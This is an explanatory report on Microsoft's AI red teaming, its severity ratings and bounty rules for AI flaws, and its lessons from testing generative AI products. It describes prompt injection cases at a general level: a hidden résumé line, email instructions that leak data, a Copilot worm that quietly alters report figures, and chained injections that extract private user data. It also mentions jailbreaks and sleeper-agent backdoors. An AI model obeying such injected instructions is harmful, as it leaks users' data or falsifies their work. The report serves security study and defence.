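# Microsoft's research on AI red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

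## Microsoft's AI Red Team and the security terms it uses

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 Microsoft feature, Ray traces the name to Cold War exercises of the US Defense Department, in which red teams acted as the Soviets and blue teams as the United States and its allies. A few decades later, computer security specialists borrowed the name for staff who try to break their employer's technology before outsiders do. Microsoft has had a red team for artificial intelligence since 2018. Most of its recent targets are products that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot run on these models.

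Much of Microsoft's published work on AI safety uses the vocabulary of computer security, such as attackers, weaknesses, severity ratings and fixes. Researchers elsewhere often start by asking instead whether a model's goals match what its developers intended. As early as 2020, Microsoft wrote in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think*, "We think that securing ML [machine learning] systems is an infosec [information security] problem."

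### Who publishes

The AI Red Team attacks Microsoft's models and products, mostly before release, and reports what it finds. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team's review of its own work, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) state that the red team only identifies risks and that product teams have the resources to develop fixes.

Vulnerability reports from outside Microsoft go to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which rates and handles vulnerabilities in all of the company's software. It also manages the bug bounty programs through which outside researchers report flaws, as Ho describes in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*. Microsoft Research studies attacks and defenses. It found that editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons can plant hidden behavior in an AI agent (a model that plans steps and uses tools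 to carry out a task), as the company announced in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Several of the best-known jailbreak papers come from the office of Mark Russinovich. *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, introduced him as chief technology officer and technical fellow of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

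These groups overlap. Russinovich is a co-author of the red team's review, and red team members wrote *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from Defender, Microsoft's security product line. All of these researchers work for the company whose products they test, so independent replication of their results is important.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 and, according to Ray, staffed it with cybersecurity experts, as was traditional. Chatbots like today's did not yet exist, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the early work concentrated on ordinary security vulnerabilities and on evasion attacks against older machine-learning models. An evasion attack changes an input so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might alter a malicious file until a virus detector passes it as clean.

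In 2019 the team published a list of the ways machine learning fails, and in October 2020 Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government. Eleven organizations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The matrix is a table whose columns are the stages of an attack, with each column listing techniques an attacker might use at that stage. Microsoft copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's existing table of attacks on computer networks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework. The matrix included only attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against working commercial systems. Some of the content came from Microsoft's own experience. For example, attackers who steal a copy of a model usually want it to work out how to evade the original, and they combine such methods with older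 ones like phishing.

Microsoft justified the project with a survey of 28 organizations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and Microsoft was preparing tools of its own. By December 2021, according to Microsoft, the matrix had evolved into MITRE ATLAS, and the red team still maps its attack techniques to ATLAS where it can.

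One of those tools was Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open-source software in May 2021, although a company history written in 2023 gives the year as 2020. Microsoft said it began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one particular model, and grew into a general tool for attacking many models at scale. Counterfit mostly provided a common command line for attack libraries that researchers had already published, and it borrowed its workflow and terms from Metasploit, a tool that professional penetration testers know well. A team could run the same attacks against a model repeatedly to check whether its fixes were working. The CyberWire's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* introduced Will Pearce as an AI red team lead from the Azure Trustworthy ML group, which suggests that the work was based in that group at the time. The team later built another toolkit, PyRIT, for generative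 models.

Generative AI changed the red team's work. Before Microsoft built its Bing Chat search assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4, its responsible AI specialists tested the model. Microsoft wrote in August 2023 that dozens of security and responsible AI experts had also spent hundreds of hours probing the assistant before its release that February. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how its red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* found this an odd example to boast of, since Bing Chat produced abusive replies after launch and Microsoft soon had to restrict the number of chats. OpenAI had reportedly warned against launching early. Microsoft gave the hours of testing but did not list the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers missed the abusive replies or reported them and Microsoft released the product anyway.

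The team has since relied more on people outside the company. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which includes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and a network of specialists who can join the team's tests. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the alliance is needed because no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise the work now requires.

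### One stream of text

Most of the attacks the team studies depend on how a language model receives its input. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The product's software takes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and adds the user's message and then the text of the page. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes its answer from the whole sequence.

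Developers mark where each part of the input begins, but the marks are only more tokens. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the system prompt than a stray sentence on a web page, but it cannot guarantee this. Database software handles a similar problem by taking commands and data through separate channels, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model receives both through one channel, which Ho calls "a single, continuous stream of text". The weakness is hard to train away because it is so close to what makes the models useful. Microsoft (2025) explained in an MSRC post that developers deliberately train models to carry out instructions that arrive in their input, and that text from an attacker can look like such an instruction.

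A guardrail is any training, filter or instruction meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. A jailbreak is user input that gets past the guardrails. In an April 2024 post, Microsoft gave the harmless example of someone persuading a company's assistant to talk like a pirate, which its operator never approved. The same post puts detailed instructions for illegal activities at the serious end of the range.

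In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party rather than the user. For example, a job applicant adds a line to a résumé, in text invisible to human readers, asking for the résumé to be ranked first. When the recruiter tells an AI tool to rank the applicants, the tool reads the hidden line along with everything else, and the recruiter may never find out.

Microsoft's labels for these attacks vary. The April 2024 post calls them user and cross prompt injection (UPIA and XPIA), though elsewhere the X stands for "cross-domain". Two months later Microsoft counted indirect injection as one of two families of jailbreak. Whatever the labels, the two attacks differ in who wrote the hostile text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection, where the attacker may gain the use of whatever the assistant can reach on the user's behalf,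 such as a mailbox or a shared folder. Ho therefore rates indirect attacks as the greater risk, although jailbreaks are better known. In the year of agent tests behind Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), the red team also found that injection through outside content remained the most reliable way to get a first foothold.

### Asset, attacker, weakness, impact, fix

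Security engineers describe a threat by asking what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what weakness they could exploit, what damage follows and what would stop the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar scheme that covers the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness and the impact. They illustrate it with an assistant that summarizes email. The asset is the user's data and computer. The attacker is a scammer who sends a message with hidden instructions. The weakness is that the model does not reliably distinguish instructions from data. If the assistant then shows the user a malicious link and the user clicks on it, the impact could be stolen data or malware.

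Describing a threat this way shows that the fix can be outside the model. The mail system could strip hidden text before the model reads it. The assistant could refuse to display links from unknown senders, so the scammer would gain nothing even if the injection succeeded. Microsoft's general advice, in its June 2024 jailbreak guidance, is to assume that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaking and to limit the damage in advance.

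Layered defense, or defense in depth, means using several protections in a row because each can fail. Microsoft sorts its protections against indirect injection into those that prevent it, those that detect it and those that limit its impact. A carefully written system prompt is a preventive measure, while Prompt Shields, the company's commercial filter, detects injections. Access controls limit the impact, as does asking the user for approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

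Some of these protections are probabilistic. They make attacks less likely to succeed but don't guarantee that any single attempt will fail. Others are deterministic and rule out a particular attack. For example, an assistant without access to a file cannot leak it, whatever instructions reach the model. Microsoft prefers deterministic protections where possible, and concedes that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem. Three probabilistic layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would let through one in a thousand if they failed independently. Stacking them helps less than that suggests, because wording that gets past one language model may well get past a second one monitoring it.

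Researchers measure such protections by attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal under a stated test. Generative models are random by design, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time, as Microsoft pointed out in 2023. This is one reason its testers go through several rounds. If an attack works on 1% of tries and each try is independent, someone who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A low rate can therefore mean good protection against a single hostile email but rather little against a user who automates many attempts. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing whether the attackers in the test knew about the defense and could adapt to it.

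### Failures with no attacker

The security scheme does not fit some harms well. While Siva Kumar's team was looking for break-ins, Forough Poursabzi led researchers from across Microsoft who studied whether generative AI could do harm in a wider sense, through deliberate misuse or flaws nobody had noticed in training. Poursabzi belonged to Aether, the company's group on AI ethics and effects. The two efforts merged, Ray reports, and the enlarged red team took on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

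Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, from April 2025, distinguishes security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads, alters or blocks something they should not. A safety failure harms users or society, for example when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. Microsoft usually calls this second kind of harm "responsible AI harm". It covers hate speech, bias and other harmful content, and the red team works out the categories with the company's Office of Responsible AI.

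An attacker can cause a responsible AI harm, for instance by jailbreaking a chatbot to obtain hate speech, but often someone asks an ordinary question and gets a harmful answer. The red team's scheme therefore also includes benign actors, typical users who encounter a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse than the deliberate one when both produce the same harmful content, and they criticize most AI safety research for assuming hostile intent and overlooking accidental failures.

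Security thinking has least to offer when ordinary users run into faults by accident. Much of a security engineer's work consists of making attacks harder, but these users trigger faults without trying. For such faults, the important measure is how often they occur in normal use. One successful attack can prove that a hole exists, but showing how common a biased answer is requires measurement over many conversations. At Microsoft, a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team does that work. The red team passes its findings to that team before other groups decide what to do about them.

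## How Microsoft rates the severity of AI vulnerabilities

When someone reports a flaw in a Microsoft product, MSRC rates its severity using published tables that Microsoft informally calls bug bars. These list common types of vulnerability and rate them Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. Microsoft says it always gives priority to fixing Important and Critical issues, and it pays more to the people who find them.

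### From a list of threats to a severity table

Microsoft's first bug bar for machine learning had no severity ratings. Marshall, Parikh, Siva Kumar and a colleague (2019) wrote it for a working group of Aether, to supplement Microsoft's existing bug bar for ordinary software. They organized it around *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a list that Siva Kumar had drawn up with four others. The research behind that list covered accidents as well as attacks, but the bug bar included only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix.

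In one of its examples, a company trains a model on market data from a website it trusts, and an attacker who breaks into the website can corrupt the model. In another, colored light on a stop sign keeps a self-driving car from recognizing it. The entry closest to today's prompt injection is neural net reprogramming, in which an attacker uses a specially crafted query to make a system do a task its creator never intended. These descriptions could help an engineer recognize an attack, but not decide which of two attacks to fix first.

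MSRC added severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities on August 8, 2023, and announced them in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The new table sorts these vulnerabilities into three categories. In inference manipulation, the attacker changes a model's answers to particular requests without changing the model itself. In model manipulation, the attacker tampers with a model during training. In inferential information disclosure, the attacker uses a model's answers to infer secret information about the training data, the model or other people's input.

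The table covers only the kinds of vulnerability that are new with AI. If someone copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a badly configured storage account, that is an ordinary information disclosure, which MSRC already had ratings for.

MSRC also set conditions to exclude trivial findings. It used "command injection" rather than "prompt injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not by itself a vulnerability. The injected text had to change the model's behavior substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. An altered image or file counted only if it consistently caused errors and had a demonstrable effect on security, so a collection of a model's mistakes would not qualify. Someone who planted a backdoor during training had to show that it persisted in the finished model.

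### The current table

By June 2026 Microsoft had retitled the table "Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems", replaced "command injection" with "prompt injection", added a list of content-related issues and removed model manipulation. The revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* shows that the company stopped listing awards for model manipulation on September 16, 2025, to match the classification, but doesn't explain why the classification changed. One possible reason is that outside researchers can rarely access Microsoft's training systems, let alone test them legally.

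| Category | Vulnerability type | What the attacker does | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | Prompt injection | Adds instructions that the model obeys | Critical if data theft or privileged actions need no click, Important if they need one or more; no rating if only the output changes |
| Inference manipulation | Input perturbation | Alters a valid input so that the model gets it wrong | Same as for prompt injection |
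| Model manipulation (2023 version only) | Model poisoning, data poisoning | Tampers with the training process or the training data | Depended on the use of the poisoned model; higher if it could affect other users |
| Inferential information disclosure | Membership inference, property inference | Learns whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive fact about the data as a whole | Moderate for Confidential or Highly Confidential data, otherwise Low |
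| Inferential information disclosure | Attribute inference, training data reconstruction | Fills in or rebuilds individual training records | Important for Confidential or Highly Confidential data, Moderate for General, Low for Public |
| Inferential information disclosure | Model theft | Works out the model's design or weights from its answers | Critical for a Confidential or Highly Confidential model, Important for General, Low for Public |
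| Inferential information disclosure | Input extraction | Recovers what other users typed | Important for Confidential or Highly Confidential input, otherwise Low |

The four data classes come from Microsoft's bug bar for online services, which lists customer data and payment data as examples of Highly Confidential data, and secret source code as an example of Confidential data. A zip code not linked to anyone is General, and open-source code is Public.

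Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as Critical, but gives reconstructing confidential customer records from its training data the lower rating of Important. One security argument for this order is that a stolen copy helps attackers evade the original, but customers whose records leaked might well reverse it. The disclosure ratings apply only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which Microsoft does not quantify.

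Under Microsoft's current table, extracting a system prompt by any means is out of scope and "is not considered to be a vulnerability". In 2023, MSRC listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability type and said its severity would depend on how confidential the prompt was.

### One injected instruction, three outcomes

If an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to pass on the recipient's latest contract, the severity depends on what the recipient's AI assistant can do.

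If the assistant processes incoming mail automatically and can send messages, it may leak the contract without the recipient doing anything. Microsoft rates this kind of zero-click attack Critical. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed such an attack. If the assistant cannot send messages but can display a link that sends the contract's text to the attacker when the recipient clicks it, the rating drops to Important. An assistant that can do neither cannot leak the contract this way, though the instruction might still garble its summary of the email. Microsoft gives no severity rating to an attack that only influences the output, and it assesses content-related issues separately.

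The injection works equally well in all three cases, so a developer who stops the assistant from sending mail lowers the severity of the flaw without making the model more resistant to injection. This is a sensible way to rate flaws for a company deciding what to fix first, because it focuses on the damage a flaw can do.

The current table works less well when the output itself does the harm. In 2023 MSRC said it would assign higher severity to a manipulated response if other users saw it directly or if it was used in decisions that affected them. That would have covered a job applicant who used hidden text to get ranked first, since the other applicants lose out. Under the current table, the attack has no severity rating because the applicant has neither stolen data nor performed a privileged action.

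The current table has a similar problem with evasion, which it calls input perturbation. It rates evasion by the same two outcomes it uses for prompt injection, which are data theft and privileged actions, but a misclassified file does not directly cause either.

### Why a jailbreak has no severity of its own

In its June 2024 post on AI jailbreaks, Microsoft argued that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own" because a jailbreak is a technique. It said severity should depend on which guardrail failed and what happened as a result. If a jailbroken assistant shows harmful content only to the user who asked for it, Microsoft regards this as an isolated incident with limited harm. It considers the incident more severe if the system then takes automated actions or if other people can see the output.

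MSRC had applied similar reasoning in 2023, when it ruled out manipulated responses that only the attacker sees. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to insult them has not broken into a system, and treating every such conversation as an incident would leave a security team little time for other work.

The argument is weaker when the text itself is dangerous. If a user obtains instructions for making a weapon, only that user sees them, but other people are at risk. Microsoft's 2024 post includes instructions for dangerous or criminal activity in a list of jailbreak risks. The current classification also covers such instructions in its list of content-related issues, which has eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, fairness, and content on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the public cannot readily find elsewhere.

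Microsoft currently classifies content-related issues only as in or out of scope for investigation, without severity ratings. It considers how detailed the response is, how available the information already was and how the user was interacting with the product. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent and a string of swear words could therefore both be in scope, and the published scheme would not rank one above the other. MSRC's staff presumably would rank them, but outsiders cannot check how.

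### What earns a bounty

Microsoft also uses the classification to set bounty awards. Its first AI bounty program, launched in October 2023, based them on the three categories of the new table. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities* gives the maximum as $15,000 for a Critical flaw in any category and $6,000 for an Important one. Less severe flaws earned nothing. In February 2025, Microsoft made Moderate flaws eligible for up to $5,000 and began using its bug bar for online services alongside the one for AI, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025).

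Under the Copilot program's current rules, a Critical case of inference manipulation earns at most $8,000, about half the 2023 figure, and a Moderate one at most $1,000. Critical code injection, a traditional software flaw, can earn $30,000. The comparison with 2023 somewhat overstates the cut, because a report that fits several types earns the highest applicable award. A prompt injection that leaks data, for example, might count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000. Microsoft can also pay more at its discretion.

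The program typically pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to leak the system prompt or any content-related issue, however good the report. Researchers can report harmful content through MSRC's portal by selecting "AI derived harm", and Microsoft says it reviews every submission case by case. Even so, researchers have more financial incentive to look for data leaks than for ways to make a model give dangerous instructions.

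Another exclusion covers any category of vulnerability "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Read broadly, this could apply to many prompt injections, since Microsoft is constantly working on defenses against them.

The Copilot program covers consumer products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, can reach company mail and files, so a leak from it could be worse. Microsoft ran a bounty program for that product from February 17 to March 18, 2026. It was open only to participants in the company's Zero Day Quest hacking event and covered only Critical and Important flaws.

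### Reports that Microsoft declined

In January 2026, a dispute over four Copilot reports drew wider attention to the rules. Security engineer John Russell reported that both direct and indirect prompt injection could expose Copilot's system prompt. Russell also got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as text, and ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

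TecnetOne, a security company that reviewed the dispute, reports that Microsoft had judged the findings by its bug bar. Microsoft concluded that the behavior did not cross a security boundary because the effects stayed within the user's own session and Russell had gained no unauthorized data or extra privileges. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the cause could not simply be a limitation of all language models. Russell argued that Microsoft had failed to validate input properly.

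Microsoft followed its published rules, which exclude exposure of system prompts and attacks that affect only the attacker. An isolated environment is meant to let commands run without reaching anything outside it. TecnetOne also cites OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP does not consider exposure of a system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The risk arises when developers put secrets in the prompt or rely on it to enforce security. An attacker can infer many of the prompt's rules anyway by watching how the assistant behaves.

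Russell's comparison with Claude is a fair criticism of Copilot's quality. If another assistant reliably refuses these inputs, Microsoft could probably do better, though measuring the difference would take repeated trials. But the comparison does not show that Russell's methods could harm anyone else. About a week after Russell's disclosure, according to HackingPassion, Microsoft patched a one-click attack on Copilot that could leak a victim's conversation history, location and recently opened files. That attack had a victim other than the attacker, which the bug bar requires.

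It can be harder to say whether the vendor or the user is responsible for a flaw. In October 2025, the security company Tenable published *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, about a coding assistant that could pick up instructions from the name of a file. Tenable had reported the flaw through MSRC and was told that it was not a security issue because of Workspace Trust, a feature that asks programmers whether they trust a folder before the editor enables everything in it. Tenable disagreed. The vendor's position makes programmers responsible once they have agreed to trust the folder. But programmers often download other people's code, and many would not expect their assistant to follow instructions in a file name.

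There is also some evidence that an assistant's disclosures about itself can help attackers. In August 2026, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, questioned Copilot about its guardrails and used the answers to find a chain of three vulnerabilities. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft fixed the chain and scored it 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft can reasonably reply that it rated the dangerous part, the chain. But the case suggests that such answers may be useful to an attacker even if a researcher reports only them and is turned away.

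### How the ratings work in practice

The scheme works best for leaks of other people's data. On May 7, 2026, Microsoft published three information-disclosure flaws in its Copilot products, all rated Critical. It had already fixed them on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, according to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*.

But MSRC does not always follow the click rule. In January 2026 it rated a flaw in Word's Copilot Critical, although STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) records that an attack required some action by the user, which would make the flaw Important under the AI table. The flaw scored 7.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, which labels that score High rather than Critical. It would have scored 8.6 if the attack had required no user action. ThreatCluster describes another case from June 2026, SearchLeak,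 a one-click attack that could expose emails, security codes and private company files. Microsoft rated it Critical although its CVSS score was only 6.5.

In both of these examples, Microsoft's rating was stricter than the AI table suggests, for which there are a few possible explanations. The table is a guideline, and MSRC also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. MSRC may have given more weight to the online services table, where the most sensitive data usually brings a Critical rating. It also may not count ordinary use, such as asking Copilot about a document, as a click. Researchers therefore cannot reliably predict a rating from the AI table alone.

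A worm that spreads through Word documents is harder to rate. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described it in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). A document with hidden instructions can make Copilot change the figures in a report that an employee is drafting. Copilot may also copy the instructions into the new report, which can then infect later documents even if the original is gone. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a demonstration in which Copilot quietly halved the financial figures.

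The worm does not need to steal anything, so it belongs in the row with no severity rating unless MSRC counts the unwanted edits as privileged actions on the user's behalf. It also fits poorly in the list of content-related issues. The information integrity category covers content meant to deceive or manipulate public understanding. A falsified internal report may never reach the public, but a company could still lose a great deal of money by acting on it.

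Microsoft took the worm seriously, although MSRC's own table hardly covers such a flaw. Måløy reported the worm on March 6, 2026, and MSRC opened a case three days later. Microsoft released a first mitigation in April, but Måløy got around it within a week. In July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and a day later Måløy reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. Måløy published the finding after 144 days of coordination but withheld the exact wording of the attack because no robust fix was available.

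An earlier finding by Måløy shows how the two kinds of damage can overlap. According to iTnews, Microsoft used a single entry in the public vulnerability catalog to cover three ways of manipulating Copilot in Outlook through external emails. One altered meeting times in a summary, and another inserted internal material into replies to the attacker. The table would rate only the second of these two.

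Flaws that appear only as a pattern, such as bias, fit the scheme worst. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that many serious reports of bias do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and that problems in machine-learning models have to reach a threshold of statistical validity. They propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, modeled on how researchers and companies already handle security holes. Microsoft takes a partial step toward this by including biased outcomes in its list of content-related issues and letting people report them. But an outsider who gathered enough conversations to prove bias in Copilot could not expect a bounty.

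## Lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products

The AI Red Team's job is to find flaws before a product's release, while MSRC rates flaws that somebody has already found. The team's January 2025 review, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is its fullest public account of how it does this. The review draws on more than 80 operations (the team's word for its test campaigns), which covered more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

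About three-quarters of the products were software built around a model, often with its own file uploads, databases and filters. Published research more often attacks a model directly, and several of the team's lessons come from this difference. In 2021 the team mostly tested application security, but in later operations it increasingly looked for responsible AI harms.

### Two cases through the threat model

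The team's threat model covers the system, actor, weakness and impact, as well as the attack's tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method for completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps another tester would need to repeat it. The review applies the threat model to five case studies.

| System tested | Whom the testers played | Weakness | Possible impact |
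|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Too little safety training | Content that helps with illegal activities |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Too little safety training | Victims lose money or personal data |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Flawed safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Ordinary user | Bias in the model | Images that reinforce gender stereotypes |
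| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Server-side request forgery | Higher privileges inside the system |

The most conventional case involved an application that used generative AI to process videos. The testers played a hostile user and first scanned the services behind the application. One component was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for converting video. The testers uploaded a video file designed to exploit the old version, which made the server send network requests that they chose.

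Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is dangerous because the server is inside the company's network, so an attacker who controls its requests may reach resources that outsiders cannot. The last tactic was to use that access to gain higher privileges. The product's developers responded by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment without network access.

This attack did not depend on how the AI model behaved, so better safety training would not have stopped it. Isolation is a stronger fix than the update because it should block the same kind of attack even if someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg.

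In the chatbot case, the actor is a person in distress who means no harm. The testers played such a person, for example someone with depressive thoughts, in conversations of several turns and examined the replies. They did not need to get past a guardrail. The weakness was in the model's safety training, and the impact was possible harm to the user's mental health.

The five headings fit both cases, but they are more useful in the first. A developer who reads "outdated FFmpeg" knows what to change, and a tester can upload the same file again to check the fix. "Flawed safety training" gives a developer much less to act on, and a fix is harder to check because the chatbot's answers vary between attempts and even specialists may disagree about which ones are bad. The case study describes how the team tested the chatbot but doesn't give the share of conversations that went wrong.

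### Simple attacks and old flaws

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the damage a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. A model that helps with creative writing poses less risk than the same model summarizing patient records. The model's abilities also affect which attacks are likely to work. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so testing a small model with encoded requests would probably waste time. Models that follow instructions well may also be easier to jailbreak, as the team noticed with Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

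After choosing a target, testers should try simple attacks first. Much academic work on attacking models relies on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the model's output. A program can use them to adjust an input step by step until the model produces what the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. The team found that handwritten attacks often worked just as well and sometimes better. For example, the model in the first case study usually refused forbidden requests that testers typed, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image.

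Simple attacks can also do more damage when combined. In one operation, the testers got an assistant to reveal its internal functions, used an indirect prompt injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand. Testing the model alone would have missed this attack, because it relied on the software around the model.

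The review does not compare handwritten and gradient-based attacks on the same products, so the claim that simple attacks do as well rests on the team's experience. Closed access also does not fully protect a product, because attackers can compute an attack on one model and then try it on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes such transfer attacks among the conditions that a threat model should specify. The advice is still a sensible way to set priorities, because a team whose handwritten attack works can report the flaw without building anything more elaborate.

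The advice to look for old software flaws follows from the same reasoning. Microsoft lists outdated components, credentials left in source code, poor error handling, unchecked input and insecure encryption as common causes of these flaws. The team presented an early version of its lessons in late 2024 at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. The abstract, BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), ranks traditional security failures above prompt injection, even though prompt injection "gets all the attention", and cites credentials in Copilot's source code as one example. Siva Kumar made the same point about the video tool in CRN's *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, arguing that an attacker who finds an unpatched library can simply "log in" rather than break in.

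A language model can make such mistakes easier to exploit. In another example from the BlueHat talk, a simple jailbreak could have deleted tables from a live database connected to Copilot. Permission to delete tables would be risky in any software, but here an attacker could have used it just by typing a request.

In January 2025, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted a warning by Bullwinkel and colleagues that "if an LLM is supplied with untrusted input, it will produce arbitrary output". He advised developers to assume that anyone who controls more than a few sentences of a model's input can make it output anything, including commands to its tools. This assumption is pessimistic, since many injections fail, but a product that is safe under it stays safe when a new injection succeeds.

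### Where benchmarks fall short

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. It lets developers compare many models with little effort, but it covers only harms that have already been defined. Red teaming takes more work per product and can find new kinds of harm, which benchmarks may later cover. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o gained speech and vision, the red team had to consider whether the model could have a romantic relationship with a user, according to BlueHat India.

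The scam case shows how the team explores a new harm. The testers wanted to know how well a leading language model could persuade people to take risks. They used a jailbreak to get the model to accept a scammer's goal, gave it information about persuasion and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back. The resulting automated caller could hold a natural conversation, which showed that someone could build such a system from readily available parts. Measuring how many people would fall for it would require a trial with human subjects.

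Red teams can automate part of this work. In one example from the BlueHat talk, the team's toolkit, PyRIT, saved close to 160 hours of manual probing. However, the automated scorer often broke when the team tested for responsible AI harms. Microsoft says language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in specialized areas such as medicine and chemical weapons. A reviewer without the relevant training might not notice that a fluent answer about chemistry is wrong, or that it is accurate enough to be dangerous.

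Bullwinkel and colleagues also want red teams to include people with different languages and cultural backgrounds, because the same sentence may be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another. Testing how a model responds to a distressed user takes what they call emotional intelligence. The tester has to imagine how a reply would feel to that person, which is hard to write down as a scoring rule.

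"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" calls responsible AI harms "pervasive but difficult to measure", and its test of an image generator shows why. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt many times, for example 50, and labeled the people in the images by hand. A single picture of a male boss would not show bias, since a fair generator would also produce many of them. Testers have to measure the proportions across many images and decide whether to compare them with an even split or with the actual makeup of the occupation, which can give different answers.

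In this last case, the team used a fixed set of prompts, repeated trials and labeled results, which is closer to benchmarking than the paper's firm distinction between red teaming and benchmarking suggests.

### Raising the cost of an attack

The final lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, because people make mistakes, attackers keep trying and products change. Bullwinkel and colleagues put it more bluntly in an earlier abstract for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, writing that "AI safety and security will never be 'solved'". The authors therefore aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, a more modest goal borrowed from the economics of computer security.

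"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" proposes the break-fix cycle as its main method for securing AI systems. A company repeats rounds of red teaming, measurement and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft's researchers also want governments to deter attackers. They hope that prompt injection will become less of a problem, as the buffer overflow did. This memory error caused many break-ins in the early 2000s, and better design and layered defenses have since greatly reduced the problem without eliminating it.

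Making attacks more expensive works well against thieves, who can move on to easier targets. It works less well against attackers who don't care about money, and it doesn't apply to the distressed user or to someone asking for a picture of a boss.

The paper also gives no threshold for deciding when a product is safe enough to release. If testing could always go on longer, someone has to decide when to stop. Fixes can also have side effects. According to the BlueHat abstract, when developers tried to stop one facial recognition model from looking at faces, it focused more on clothing.

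### Experience without rates

The NeurIPS abstract fairly describes the lessons as "qualitative insights". Bullwinkel and colleagues selected five cases from more than 80 operations. The video case is unusual in describing its fix. The paper does not report how many operations found a serious flaw, how many flaws developers fixed or how long the fixes took. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft's products became safer between 2021 and 2024, or whether the cases are typical.

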